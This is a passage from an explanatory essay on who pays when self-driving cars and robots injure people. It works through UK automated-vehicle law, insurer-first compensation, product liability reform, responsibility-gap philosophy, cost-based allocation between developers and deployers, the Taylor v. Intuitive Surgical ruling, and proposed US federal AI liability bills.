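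The insurer can then try to recover the £80,000 from anyone who was liable to the cyclist, such as the carmaker. It has to prove what the cyclist would have had to prove, for example that the car was defective. The 2018 act therefore moves the burden of proving a defect from an injured cyclist to an insurance company, which can better afford a long lawsuit.

Police cannot charge the owner with careless driving. The government can order the authorised entity to correct the fault, and government inspectors can investigate the cause without assigning blame, much as the NTSB does. If the entity knew that its cars failed to detect unlit cyclists and hid this, the 14-year offence could apply.

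### The same collision after a missed update

Suppose instead that the entity had issued an update that would have let the car detect the cyclist, but the owner had kept postponing it. The insurer still has to pay the cyclist £80,000. The insurer can recover the money from the owner, as far as her policy allows, if she knew or should have known that the update was safety-critical, meaning that the car was unsafe to use without it. The policy may also exclude compensation for her own injuries.

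An owner would have little defence if she ignored a notification that her car might not detect cyclists, but a good one if she postponed an update described as "minor improvements". The wording would also matter if prosecutors charged her with using a car in a dangerous state, because that offence requires the danger to have been obvious when she switched the system on.

The authorised entity would also have to explain why the car could start without a critical update, since it is responsible for keeping the car safe and could have designed the system to prevent this.

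### The same collision after a late takeover

Suppose the software is up to date, but the car meets heavy rain and signals the owner to take over. Under the act, this is a transition demand. Regulations must require a signal she can perceive and enough time to respond. The car must drive safely in the meantime and handle the situation safely if she does nothing.

The act does not set a number of seconds. If the owner has ten, the car covers about 134 metres at 30 mph before her time runs out. Uber's car in Tempe gave Rafaela Vasquez 0.2 seconds. The owner's position depends on when the car hits the cyclist:

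| Time after the request | What has happened | Is the owner immune? |
|---|---|---|
| 8 seconds | She is still reading | Yes |
| 9 seconds | She took over a second ago, with the car already heading for the cyclist | Yes, if she then drove as well as a careful and competent driver would |
| 12 seconds | She is still reading, and the car is slowing down as the rules require | No |
| 12 seconds | She is still reading, and the car has carried on without coping safely | Yes, if that failure caused the offence |

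Without the immunity, she would face the same law as a driver who behaved as she did. She wouldn't automatically be guilty, but a driver who reads a book in heavy rain would be easy to convict.

In court, she must prove that her time had not run out. If she argues instead that the car failed to cope safely, she only has to produce enough evidence to raise the issue, and prosecutors must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. In either case she would probably need the car's data.

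The timing matters less to the cyclist. If the system was still engaged, the insurer pays without proof of fault. If the owner had taken over and caused the crash by driving badly, the cyclist would have to prove negligence, but the same insurer would normally pay.

### What is in force

The 2018 act's insurance rules have applied since April 2021, but only to cars that the government lists as able to drive themselves safely. The 2024 act will replace that list with its own authorisations. The official copies of the 2024 act mark Part 1, on authorised entities and operators, and the chapter on the user-in-charge as "prospective", meaning not yet in force. Shakespeare Martineau's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on* quotes the government's aim of implementing the act in 2027. Carrilho's summary for the website Net Zero Compare, updated in September 2026, still gave that year.

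Some parts of the act have taken effect before the rest. Since January 2026, the offences of tampering with a vehicle and fitting unsuitable parts have covered software, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Sections 55 and 56 of Automated Vehicles Act entered into force*. From 7 January 2027, companies may use certain marketing terms only for authorised cars, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime*. The act also makes it an offence to confuse customers about whether a car can drive itself. That offence could apply to driver-assistance systems like Autopilot, which the rest of the act largely does not cover.

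Permits for pilot passenger services became available in May 2026. The Department for Transport's *Passengers one step closer to booking taxi and bus-style self-driving vehicles* (2026) invited companies to apply and promised strict safety checks. However, the civil penalties for breaking permit conditions did not take effect when the scheme began, according to Digital Policy Alert's notice on Part 5.

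London's first paid service, run by Uber and the British company Wayve, began carrying passengers on 3 September under ordinary private hire licences rather than a permit, as Popa (2026) explains in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*. At that time, no operator had completed even the first stage of the permit process in London. The driver must be ready to intervene and is legally responsible throughout the journey, which is much the same position as Vasquez's. The immunity would not protect the driver even if it were in force, because it covers only cars that nobody has to monitor.

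Waymo hoped to offer driverless rides in London in 2026, and the Chinese company Baidu planned a public service for 2027, according to The Business Times' *Uber and Wayve win licences for supervised robotaxis in London*. The government grants the permits, but Transport for London (TfL), the city's transport authority, must consent to taxi-like services. If TfL does not answer within six weeks, or refuses without giving written reasons, the law treats it as having consented.

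No driverless service had launched as of October, according to the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026). The committee wanted Transport for London to have the power to grant permits itself. It also doubted that safety results from American cities would carry over to London's streets, which is reasonable given how much Waymo's results varied between Phoenix and San Francisco.

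### Whether the insurer should pay first

The drawback of paying victims quickly is that the insurer bears the loss if it can't prove that the car was defective. It will probably pass that loss on to car owners through higher premiums. Owners would then pay for some of the developers' mistakes, and developers would have less reason to prevent them.

Insurers can charge more to cover models that crash often, which would make those models harder to sell. The government can also punish an authorised entity whether or not an insurer recovers its money. Both pressures should help, but premiums are an imprecise incentive when a model is new and has few claims.

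Insurers also depend on evidence that the companies hold. The law firm Kennedys (2024) reports that the government has acknowledged that insurers will need a car's data to check that it was driving itself and to identify who was responsible. The 2024 act lets the government require companies to share data with insurers. This could answer the objection, but only if the regulations specify which data companies must hand over and how soon.

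The rule removes the argument about fault, but a victim can still end up in a dispute about causation. If someone runs out in front of an automated car that brakes perfectly, the insurer could argue that the car did not cause the accident. The victim would then have to prove that it did, perhaps using the same sensor data that insurers worry about.

I would still rather be the cyclist in Leeds than the hotel guest in Berlin.

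### Robots that are not cars

No insurer has to pay first when a factory robot arm or humanoid robot hurts someone. On 7 July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group chaired by a senior judge and supported by the Ministry of Justice, published a statement on liability for AI harms, according to Fountain Court's *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026). Stevens & Bolton's *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) explains that the statement is non-binding guidance on the law of England and Wales.

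The taskforce reasons that because an AI system is not a legal person, a human or a company must be liable for any harm it causes. SCL's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce launches consultation on liability for AI harms* (2026) reports the taskforce's view, in its January draft, that contracts usually divide losses between the companies in a supply chain. An injured person outside those contracts normally relies on negligence or on the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which imposes strict liability for defective products.

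The final version kept this approach and added an analysis of non-delegable duties, according to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026). An organisation cannot escape these duties by giving the work to someone else. A hospital that owes such a duty to a patient might therefore remain liable if a contractor's robot injured her.

Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* says developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable harm further down the supply chain. That protection should be weaker for a developer that markets its model for controlling robots, because a collision with a person is easy to foresee.

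SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports the taskforce's conclusion that English law can largely deal with AI harms without a special liability regime. Part of the taskforce's job is to promote the use of English law, so this conclusion is unsurprising. The taskforce may be right that the law gives an injured person a claim, but she still has to prove it.

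The Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms for England and Wales, is more concerned about proof. The Law Commission's *Product liability* notes that reported cases under the 1987 act are few but suggest that claimants may struggle to prove a defect and its causal link to their injury, particularly in complex technical cases. On 8 October 2026 it opened a consultation on changing the act. Its provisional proposals would:

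- treat software and AI systems as products, including those that customers download
- let courts presume a defect in cases with exceptional difficulties of evidence, unless the defendant disproves it
- make online marketplaces and other companies in the supply chain potentially liable
- clarify who is liable after someone substantially modifies a product
- restart the long-stop period, the final time limit for claims, when a producer substantially modifies a product

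The presumption would matter most to someone injured by a robot that runs on a trained model, as would the EU's rule on excessive difficulty. But the "exceptional" test may be hard to meet, and the proposed presumption looks narrower than the EU directive's, which also covers obvious malfunctions and missing evidence.

The proposals could also help motor insurers, who rely on the same product liability law to recover what they pay out. If software counted as a product, an insurer could claim against the developer of a faulty driving system without proving carelessness.

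The consultation closes on 14 January 2027, and the commission expects to publish its final report late that year. The government would then have to decide whether to legislate, so the 1987 act is likely to govern robot injuries in Britain for some time after the EU's new rules begin.

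## How responsibility should be divided between developer and deployer

British law will name the responsible company in advance, but only for self-driving cars. After an injury from any other machine, someone still has to decide how to divide responsibility between the developer and the deployer. Some philosophers doubt that either deserves the blame when a machine has learned its own behaviour.

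### Machines that learn and the "responsibility gap"

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. The operator of an ordinary machine is responsible while it behaves as the operating manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. For example, someone who burns the house down with a candle is responsible for the fire, unless the candle exploded.

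No manual can describe everything a machine will do if it keeps learning after it is sold. Matthias imagines an advanced version of Aibo, Sony's robot dog, which discovers that galloping saves battery power. It gallops around the apartment and injures a small child. Neither Sony nor the parents told it to gallop. Matthias argues that in a growing number of such cases nobody has enough control to be responsible, and he calls this the responsibility gap. He considers it unrealistic for society to close the gap by giving up learning machines.

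Matthias is right that nobody could have predicted the gallop. But anyone who lets a robot dog experiment with its walk in a family home can predict that it might run into someone, and the manufacturer could have capped its speed. He nearly concedes this in a footnote about lifts that learn, where he writes that the maker might still be responsible for selling them without properly advertising their dangers, although a safe alternative might not exist. He treats this as a separate point, but it could be enough for the injured child's parents to hold the manufacturer responsible.

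In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, the philosopher Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. He describes moral responsibility as a flexible process that can adapt to new kinds of machine. Similarly, people already hold dog owners responsible for bites they did not foresee.

Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, goes further and argues that too many people are responsible. His argument begins with a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. It would still be callous of the driver to shrug and walk away. Kiener concludes that people must answer for a harm if they caused it and had an obligation to guard against it, even if they were not at fault. If software drives the lorry, the engineers, testers, compliance officers, interface designers and users may all fit that description.

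Kiener's view explains well what the victim's family can reasonably ask for, but it does not determine who should pay. He separates answering for a harm from legal liability, and the lorry driver could meet his duty by explaining honestly what happened and apologising.

Strict liability makes companies pay for defective machines without requiring anyone to be blamed for a particular movement, so the responsibility gap is a smaller problem in law than in philosophy. A gap remains when the machine was not defective and nobody was careless, because the victim then usually bears the loss. Lawmakers can close that gap without resolving the philosophical question, as Britain did by making insurers pay first for harm caused by automated cars.

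### When the nearest person takes the blame

Blame can also fall on the nearest human operator, even one who had little control over the machine. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this operator to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, because blaming the operator protects the technology's reputation.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Operators shut off emergency pumps that were cooling the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water, and the reading the operators relied on wrongly suggested there was plenty. Managers had also ignored repeated trouble with the filters whose blockage started the accident.

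Safety rules alone can create a crumple zone. Under the American certification rules that Elish describes, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the pilot then fails, only the pilot is recorded as being at fault, even if people generally handle sudden takeovers badly. Britain's rules for self-driving cars could have the same effect if they give drivers too little time to respond.

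Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The screen showed that the machine had not delivered a dose when it had, so technicians repeated the treatment. Newspapers blamed the computer. Elish notes that the accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. This is a good reason to wait for a machine's logs before assigning blame.

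Elish writes about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability. She accepts that the operators at Three Mile Island made mistakes. A supervisor is still at fault for a lapse they had the information, time and authority to avoid.

When a remote supervisor clears an alarm without looking at the camera, who is to blame depends partly on her workload. If each robot raises two alarms an hour and a proper check takes 90 seconds, a supervisor watching thirty robots has 90 minutes of checking to do every hour, so the company that designed the job is mainly to blame. If she watches only ten, the checks take 30 minutes an hour and she no longer has that excuse. Rafaela Vasquez, whom prosecutors charged over the death in Tempe, is a harder case because she had time to watch the road but Uber had made her lapse likely.

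### Who can prevent the injury most cheaply

An economic approach divides responsibility to reduce the total cost of accidents rather than to assign blame. Guido Calabresi, a legal scholar, argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should generally put the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, which gives that party a financial reason to prevent such accidents.

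Suppose a developer has sold robots to 100 warehouses. Over the robots' ten-year life, it expects one injury per warehouse, with a loss of $200,000 each time. The developer could write better detection software for $1.5 million, which would prevent 80% of the injuries. Alternatively, each warehouse could put up a fence for $40,000, which would prevent 90% of them. If the two measures fail independently, the totals for all 100 warehouses are:

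| Precaution | Cost of precaution | Remaining injury losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $20 million | $20 million |
| Software only | $1.5 million | $4 million | $5.5 million |
| Fences only | $4 million | $2 million | $6 million |
| Both | $5.5 million | $0.4 million | $5.9 million |

The software is the cheapest solution, so Calabresi's rule would make the developer liable. With only ten warehouses, however, the software would still cost $1.5 million and the total would be $1.9 million, compared with $600,000 for fences, so the deployers should be liable. The two solutions cost the same at 75 warehouses. A developer pays for software once and can copy it to every robot, so the case for developer liability gets stronger as sales grow.

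The table also shows that adding fences to the improved software would prevent another 18 injuries for $4 million, or about $222,000 each. Under this approach, the fences are not worth their cost because preventing an injury is valued at $200,000. A slightly higher figure for pain would reverse that result, and the people who might break a leg have no say in the figure, which makes the approach uncomfortable.

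Sometimes neither company can prevent the injury alone. Suppose workers have to share the aisles with the robots, so fences are impossible, and the robots can't see around corners. The developer could write software that detects electronic tags, at a cost of $15,000 per warehouse. The deployer would have to buy the tags and make sure workers wear them, which would cost $120,000 over ten years. Together these measures would prevent 95% of the expected $200,000 loss, or $190,000, but neither works without the other.

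If the developer and deployer split the loss equally, the deployer would not buy the tags, because they would cost it $120,000 and save it only $95,000, even though they would save more than they cost overall. A better rule makes a company that skips its own precaution pay the whole loss if the other company has taken its precaution. Once the developer has written the software, the deployer must choose between paying $120,000 for tags and paying an expected $200,000 in damages, so it buys the tags.

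Workers' compensation weakens the deployer's incentive to prevent injuries to its own employees. The deployer may pay much less than the full loss, even when installing a fence would have been the cheapest way to prevent the injury.

### Warning the company that buys the machine

A deployer can take the right precautions only if it knows about the danger. The Washington Supreme Court considered who should receive warnings in a case about the da Vinci, a surgical robot made by Intuitive Surgical. The robot does not choose its own actions, because a surgeon controls its instruments remotely. But the manufacturer, the hospital that bought the robot and the surgeon who used it had roles much like those of a developer, a deployer and a user.

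In 2008 Dr Scott Bildsten used the robot to remove Fred Taylor's prostate at Harrison Medical Center. It was his first unsupervised operation with the robot, after two supervised ones. Intuitive had advised surgeons to begin with simple cases and to avoid patients with a body mass index of 30 or more or previous lower abdominal surgery. Taylor had an index of 39 and had undergone three such surgeries. His rectal wall tore during the operation. He became incontinent, could no longer walk unaided, and died about four years later.

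The doctors and the hospital settled before trial, leaving Intuitive as the only defendant. The jury found that the company had not been negligent in warning Bildsten. But the trial judge had not told the jury that Intuitive also had a duty to warn the hospital, so in 2017 the Supreme Court threw out the verdict and ordered a new trial.

Justice Owens (2017), writing for the majority in *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical, Inc*, reasoned that the hospital, Harrison, needed the warnings because it decided which surgeons could use the robot. Owens compared this to an aircraft manufacturer giving the manual to the airline as well as the pilots. Harrison required only two supervised operations, while two other Washington hospitals required three and four. Experts testified that surgeons needed 150 to 250 procedures to become confident with the machine. A hospital that understood the risks could have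 required more practice or kept beginners from operating on patients like Taylor.

Intuitive relied on the "learned intermediary" doctrine, which lets a manufacturer satisfy its duty to warn a patient by warning the doctor. The court held that the doctrine did not cover the duty to warn the hospital, because a surgeon has no duty to pass a manufacturer's warnings on to it. The court also held that strict liability, not negligence, applied to the claim about inadequate warnings.

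In dissent, Justice Madsen agreed that Intuitive had to warn the hospital but argued that only the hospital could sue if Intuitive didn't. That would make the duty much weaker, since the patient suffers most from a missing warning. Her stronger objection was that Taylor's widow had already settled with the hospital over its approval of the surgeon and now seemed to want money from Intuitive for the same failure.

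The ruling did not make Intuitive liable. At a new trial, the jury could still decide that the surgeon's disregard of specific warnings was the real cause of the injuries. It could also reduce the damages if Taylor was partly at fault.

Miller (2017), in *Washington Supreme Court Extends Medical-Device Manufacturers' Duty to Warn*, called the decision an unwarranted expansion of the law. The law firm Morrison Foerster thought courts elsewhere were unlikely to follow it. A commentary on the legal website JD Supra suggested the decision might apply to any manufacturer that sells through intermediaries.

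The reasoning applies well to robots, however widely it applies in law. A shift supervisor may be able to stop a robot but not change the warehouse's layout or speed limits. If an update changes how the robot detects people, a notice on the supervisor's screen is not enough, because the managers who set those limits may never see it.

### Strict liability or negligence for developers

Strict liability is easier on victims because they don't have to prove that the developer was careless, which might require years of engineering records and an expert to interpret them. The advantage is smaller for design defects, because arguments about whether a safer design was feasible are similar to those in a negligence case.

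The two rules also give developers different incentives. The economist Steven Shavell showed in "Strict Liability versus Negligence" (1980) that either rule can lead a company to take sensible precautions, but that negligence can leave too many dangerous products in use. In the example of the 100 warehouses, 20 injuries remain after the software fix, an expected loss of $40,000 per warehouse. Under negligence, a developer that has taken reasonable care owes nothing for these injuries. Under strict liability, it would have to pay for them and would add about $40,000 to the price for each warehouse. A warehouse that gains only $25,000 from the robots would then stop using them, which is the right result because the robots cost injured people more than they earn the warehouse.

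If a court finds the improved software reasonably safe, product liability law gives the 20 injured people nothing from the developer under either rule. Shavell's argument is therefore a reason to go beyond current law, for instance by making an insurer pay whether or not the software was defective.

Making developers pay for every injury could also discourage safer machines. Suppose human forklift drivers injure five visitors per million hours, robots doing the same work injure two, and each injury causes a loss of $200,000. Under strict liability for all harm, the robots' developer would pay $400,000 per million hours. If victims can prove carelessness in only one of the five accidents with human drivers, the forklifts' operators would pay $200,000. The developer would pay twice as much even though its robots injure fewer than half as many people.

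The best answer is to apply the same liability rule to forklifts and robots, so that forklifts cost $1 million and robots $400,000. If that is politically impossible, the extra cost to robots is a serious objection to strict liability. However, a developer that pays for every injury saves money whenever it prevents one, while a developer under negligence has little financial reason to be safer than the courts require.

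On balance, developers should be strictly liable for defects, since they can correct every copy of the software and have the best evidence of how it works. A negligence standard suits deployers better, because a court can judge whether a particular layout, speed or staffing level was sensible. A company that changes the machine's behaviour should take on the developer's liability for that change, as it does under the EU rules.

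### Sharing $1 million when the deployer is bankrupt

Suppose a robot injures a visitor, causing $1,000,000 in losses. The jury assigns 50% of the fault to the developer, 30% to the deployer and 20% to the visitor. If the developer and deployer can both pay, the developer ends up paying $500,000 and the deployer $300,000, and the visitor bears the remaining $200,000. The result is the same under several liability and joint and several liability.

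The choice matters if the deployer is bankrupt and pays nothing:

| Rule | Developer pays | Visitor bears |
|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Joint and several liability | $800,000 | $200,000 |
| Missing share divided by fault | $714,286 | $285,714 |

The visitor loses the deployer's $300,000 share under several liability. Under joint and several liability, she can collect it from the developer, but the developer's right to repayment from the deployer is worthless. Some states use the compromise in the last row, which divides the missing $300,000 between the developer and the visitor in proportion to their fault, five to two.

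Other states make a defendant pay the whole sum only if its share of the fault is large enough. In Texas the share must generally exceed 50%, so this developer would owe $500,000. If the jury had put 51% of the fault on the developer and 29% on the deployer, the developer would owe $800,000.

Joint liability seems fair here because the developer was more at fault than the visitor. It is harder to defend if the developer was only 5% at fault, the deployer 75% and the visitor 20%. The developer would still owe $800,000, even though the visitor's share of the fault was four times as large.

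Worse, several liability rewards companies for blaming people who have no money. In this example, each percentage point of fault that the developer shifts to an operator with no money saves the developer $10,000 and costs the visitor the same amount. Tesla's 33% share of the fault for the Key Largo crash limited its compensatory damages in the same way. Joint liability removes most of this incentive and gives developers a reason to check that their customers can pay for the injuries they cause.

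### Repayment, indemnities and insurance

A developer that has paid more than its share can usually seek the excess from the other companies at fault. If the deployer in the example were solvent and the visitor collected all $800,000 from the developer, the developer could recover $300,000.

The companies can agree on a different division in advance through an indemnity clause, in which one company promises to repay the other for certain losses. If the deployer had promised to cover every injury caused by the robot, the developer could claim back the full $800,000. A narrower clause might make the deployer pay only when it runs the robot above the speed limit in the manual. Litton had no such promise when it tried to recover money from Ford after Robert Williams's death.

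The visitor can normally ignore these agreements, because a contract between two companies cannot take away the rights of someone who did not agree to it. Otherwise, a developer could sell its robots through a company that had no assets but agreed to accept all the liability. The developer would keep the profits, and injured people would have no one to sue who could pay them.

An indemnity protects the developer only if the company that gave it has the money to honor it, so a careful developer also asks for proof of insurance. If the bankrupt deployer had a liability policy that covered its $300,000 share, the visitor could receive the full $800,000 under either rule in the table. Compulsory insurance could therefore protect victims without making the developer pay for the deployer's mistakes. The required coverage has to be high enough, though. The $10,000 that Arizona requires for delivery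 robots would cover only a thirtieth of this deployer's share.

Insurance can also make companies careless, since someone else pays for the injuries. Insurers try to prevent this by charging more after accidents, inspecting sites, and making customers pay the first part of each loss. They may also exclude some accidents. If the deployer's policy excludes injuries at speeds above the manual's limit, a visitor hurt by a speeding robot must again claim from a bankrupt company.

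### Proposals in the US Congress

The most developed proposal for a federal liability law is the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced in September 2025. It covers software that can make or facilitate "predictions, recommendations, actions, or decisions", according to their summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*. This definition is broad enough to include the software in a robot, although Durbin promoted the bill mainly as protection against harmful chatbots.

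The AI LEAD Act would make developers liable for careless design, inadequate warnings, broken express promises and unreasonably dangerous defects. PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act* explains that deployers would be liable if they substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it. Knowingly running a robot above its speed limit might count as intentional misuse, but forgetting to have its brakes inspected would not, so the victim would presumably still have to rely on state negligence law.

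Under the bill, injured people, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General could all sue within four years. According to the National Law Review, it would apply to new lawsuits over injuries that occurred before it became law, which raises questions about fairness to companies that could not have known the rules. The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee, and in late August 2026 PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* still listed it as introduced.

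Senator Marsha Blackburn's March 2026 draft of the Trump America AI Act would make developers and deployers jointly and severally liable when both contributed to a harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026). A victim could then recover full damages from the developer if the deployer were bankrupt. The draft would also stop companies from enforcing contract terms that waive people's rights or unreasonably limit liability. If a design was "manifestly unreasonable", the victim would not have to prove that a better one existed. Blackburn had not formally introduced the draft when the law firm described it.

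Hawley announced another bill in September 2026, after AI agents attacked computer systems. It would make companies liable for designing agents recklessly and users liable for deploying them recklessly, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. Recklessness is harder to prove than negligence, so the bill would help an injured person less than the AI LEAD Act would, unless it also made other claims easier. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) notes that Hawley's call for regulation puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House, which makes the bill's prospects doubtful.

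On 7 October, Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed the CLAIM Act, which *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (Grande, 2026) describes as draft legislation. The act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). This could help bystanders injured by a machine they never bought or used.

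Senate negotiators have also drafted a bill that would give AI companies a duty of care but override state AI laws, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. If the override covered only laws written specifically for AI, people injured by robots could still sue for negligence or defective products. If it also blocked those claims, they could lose more protection than the duty of care would give them, especially if only the government could enforce that duty.
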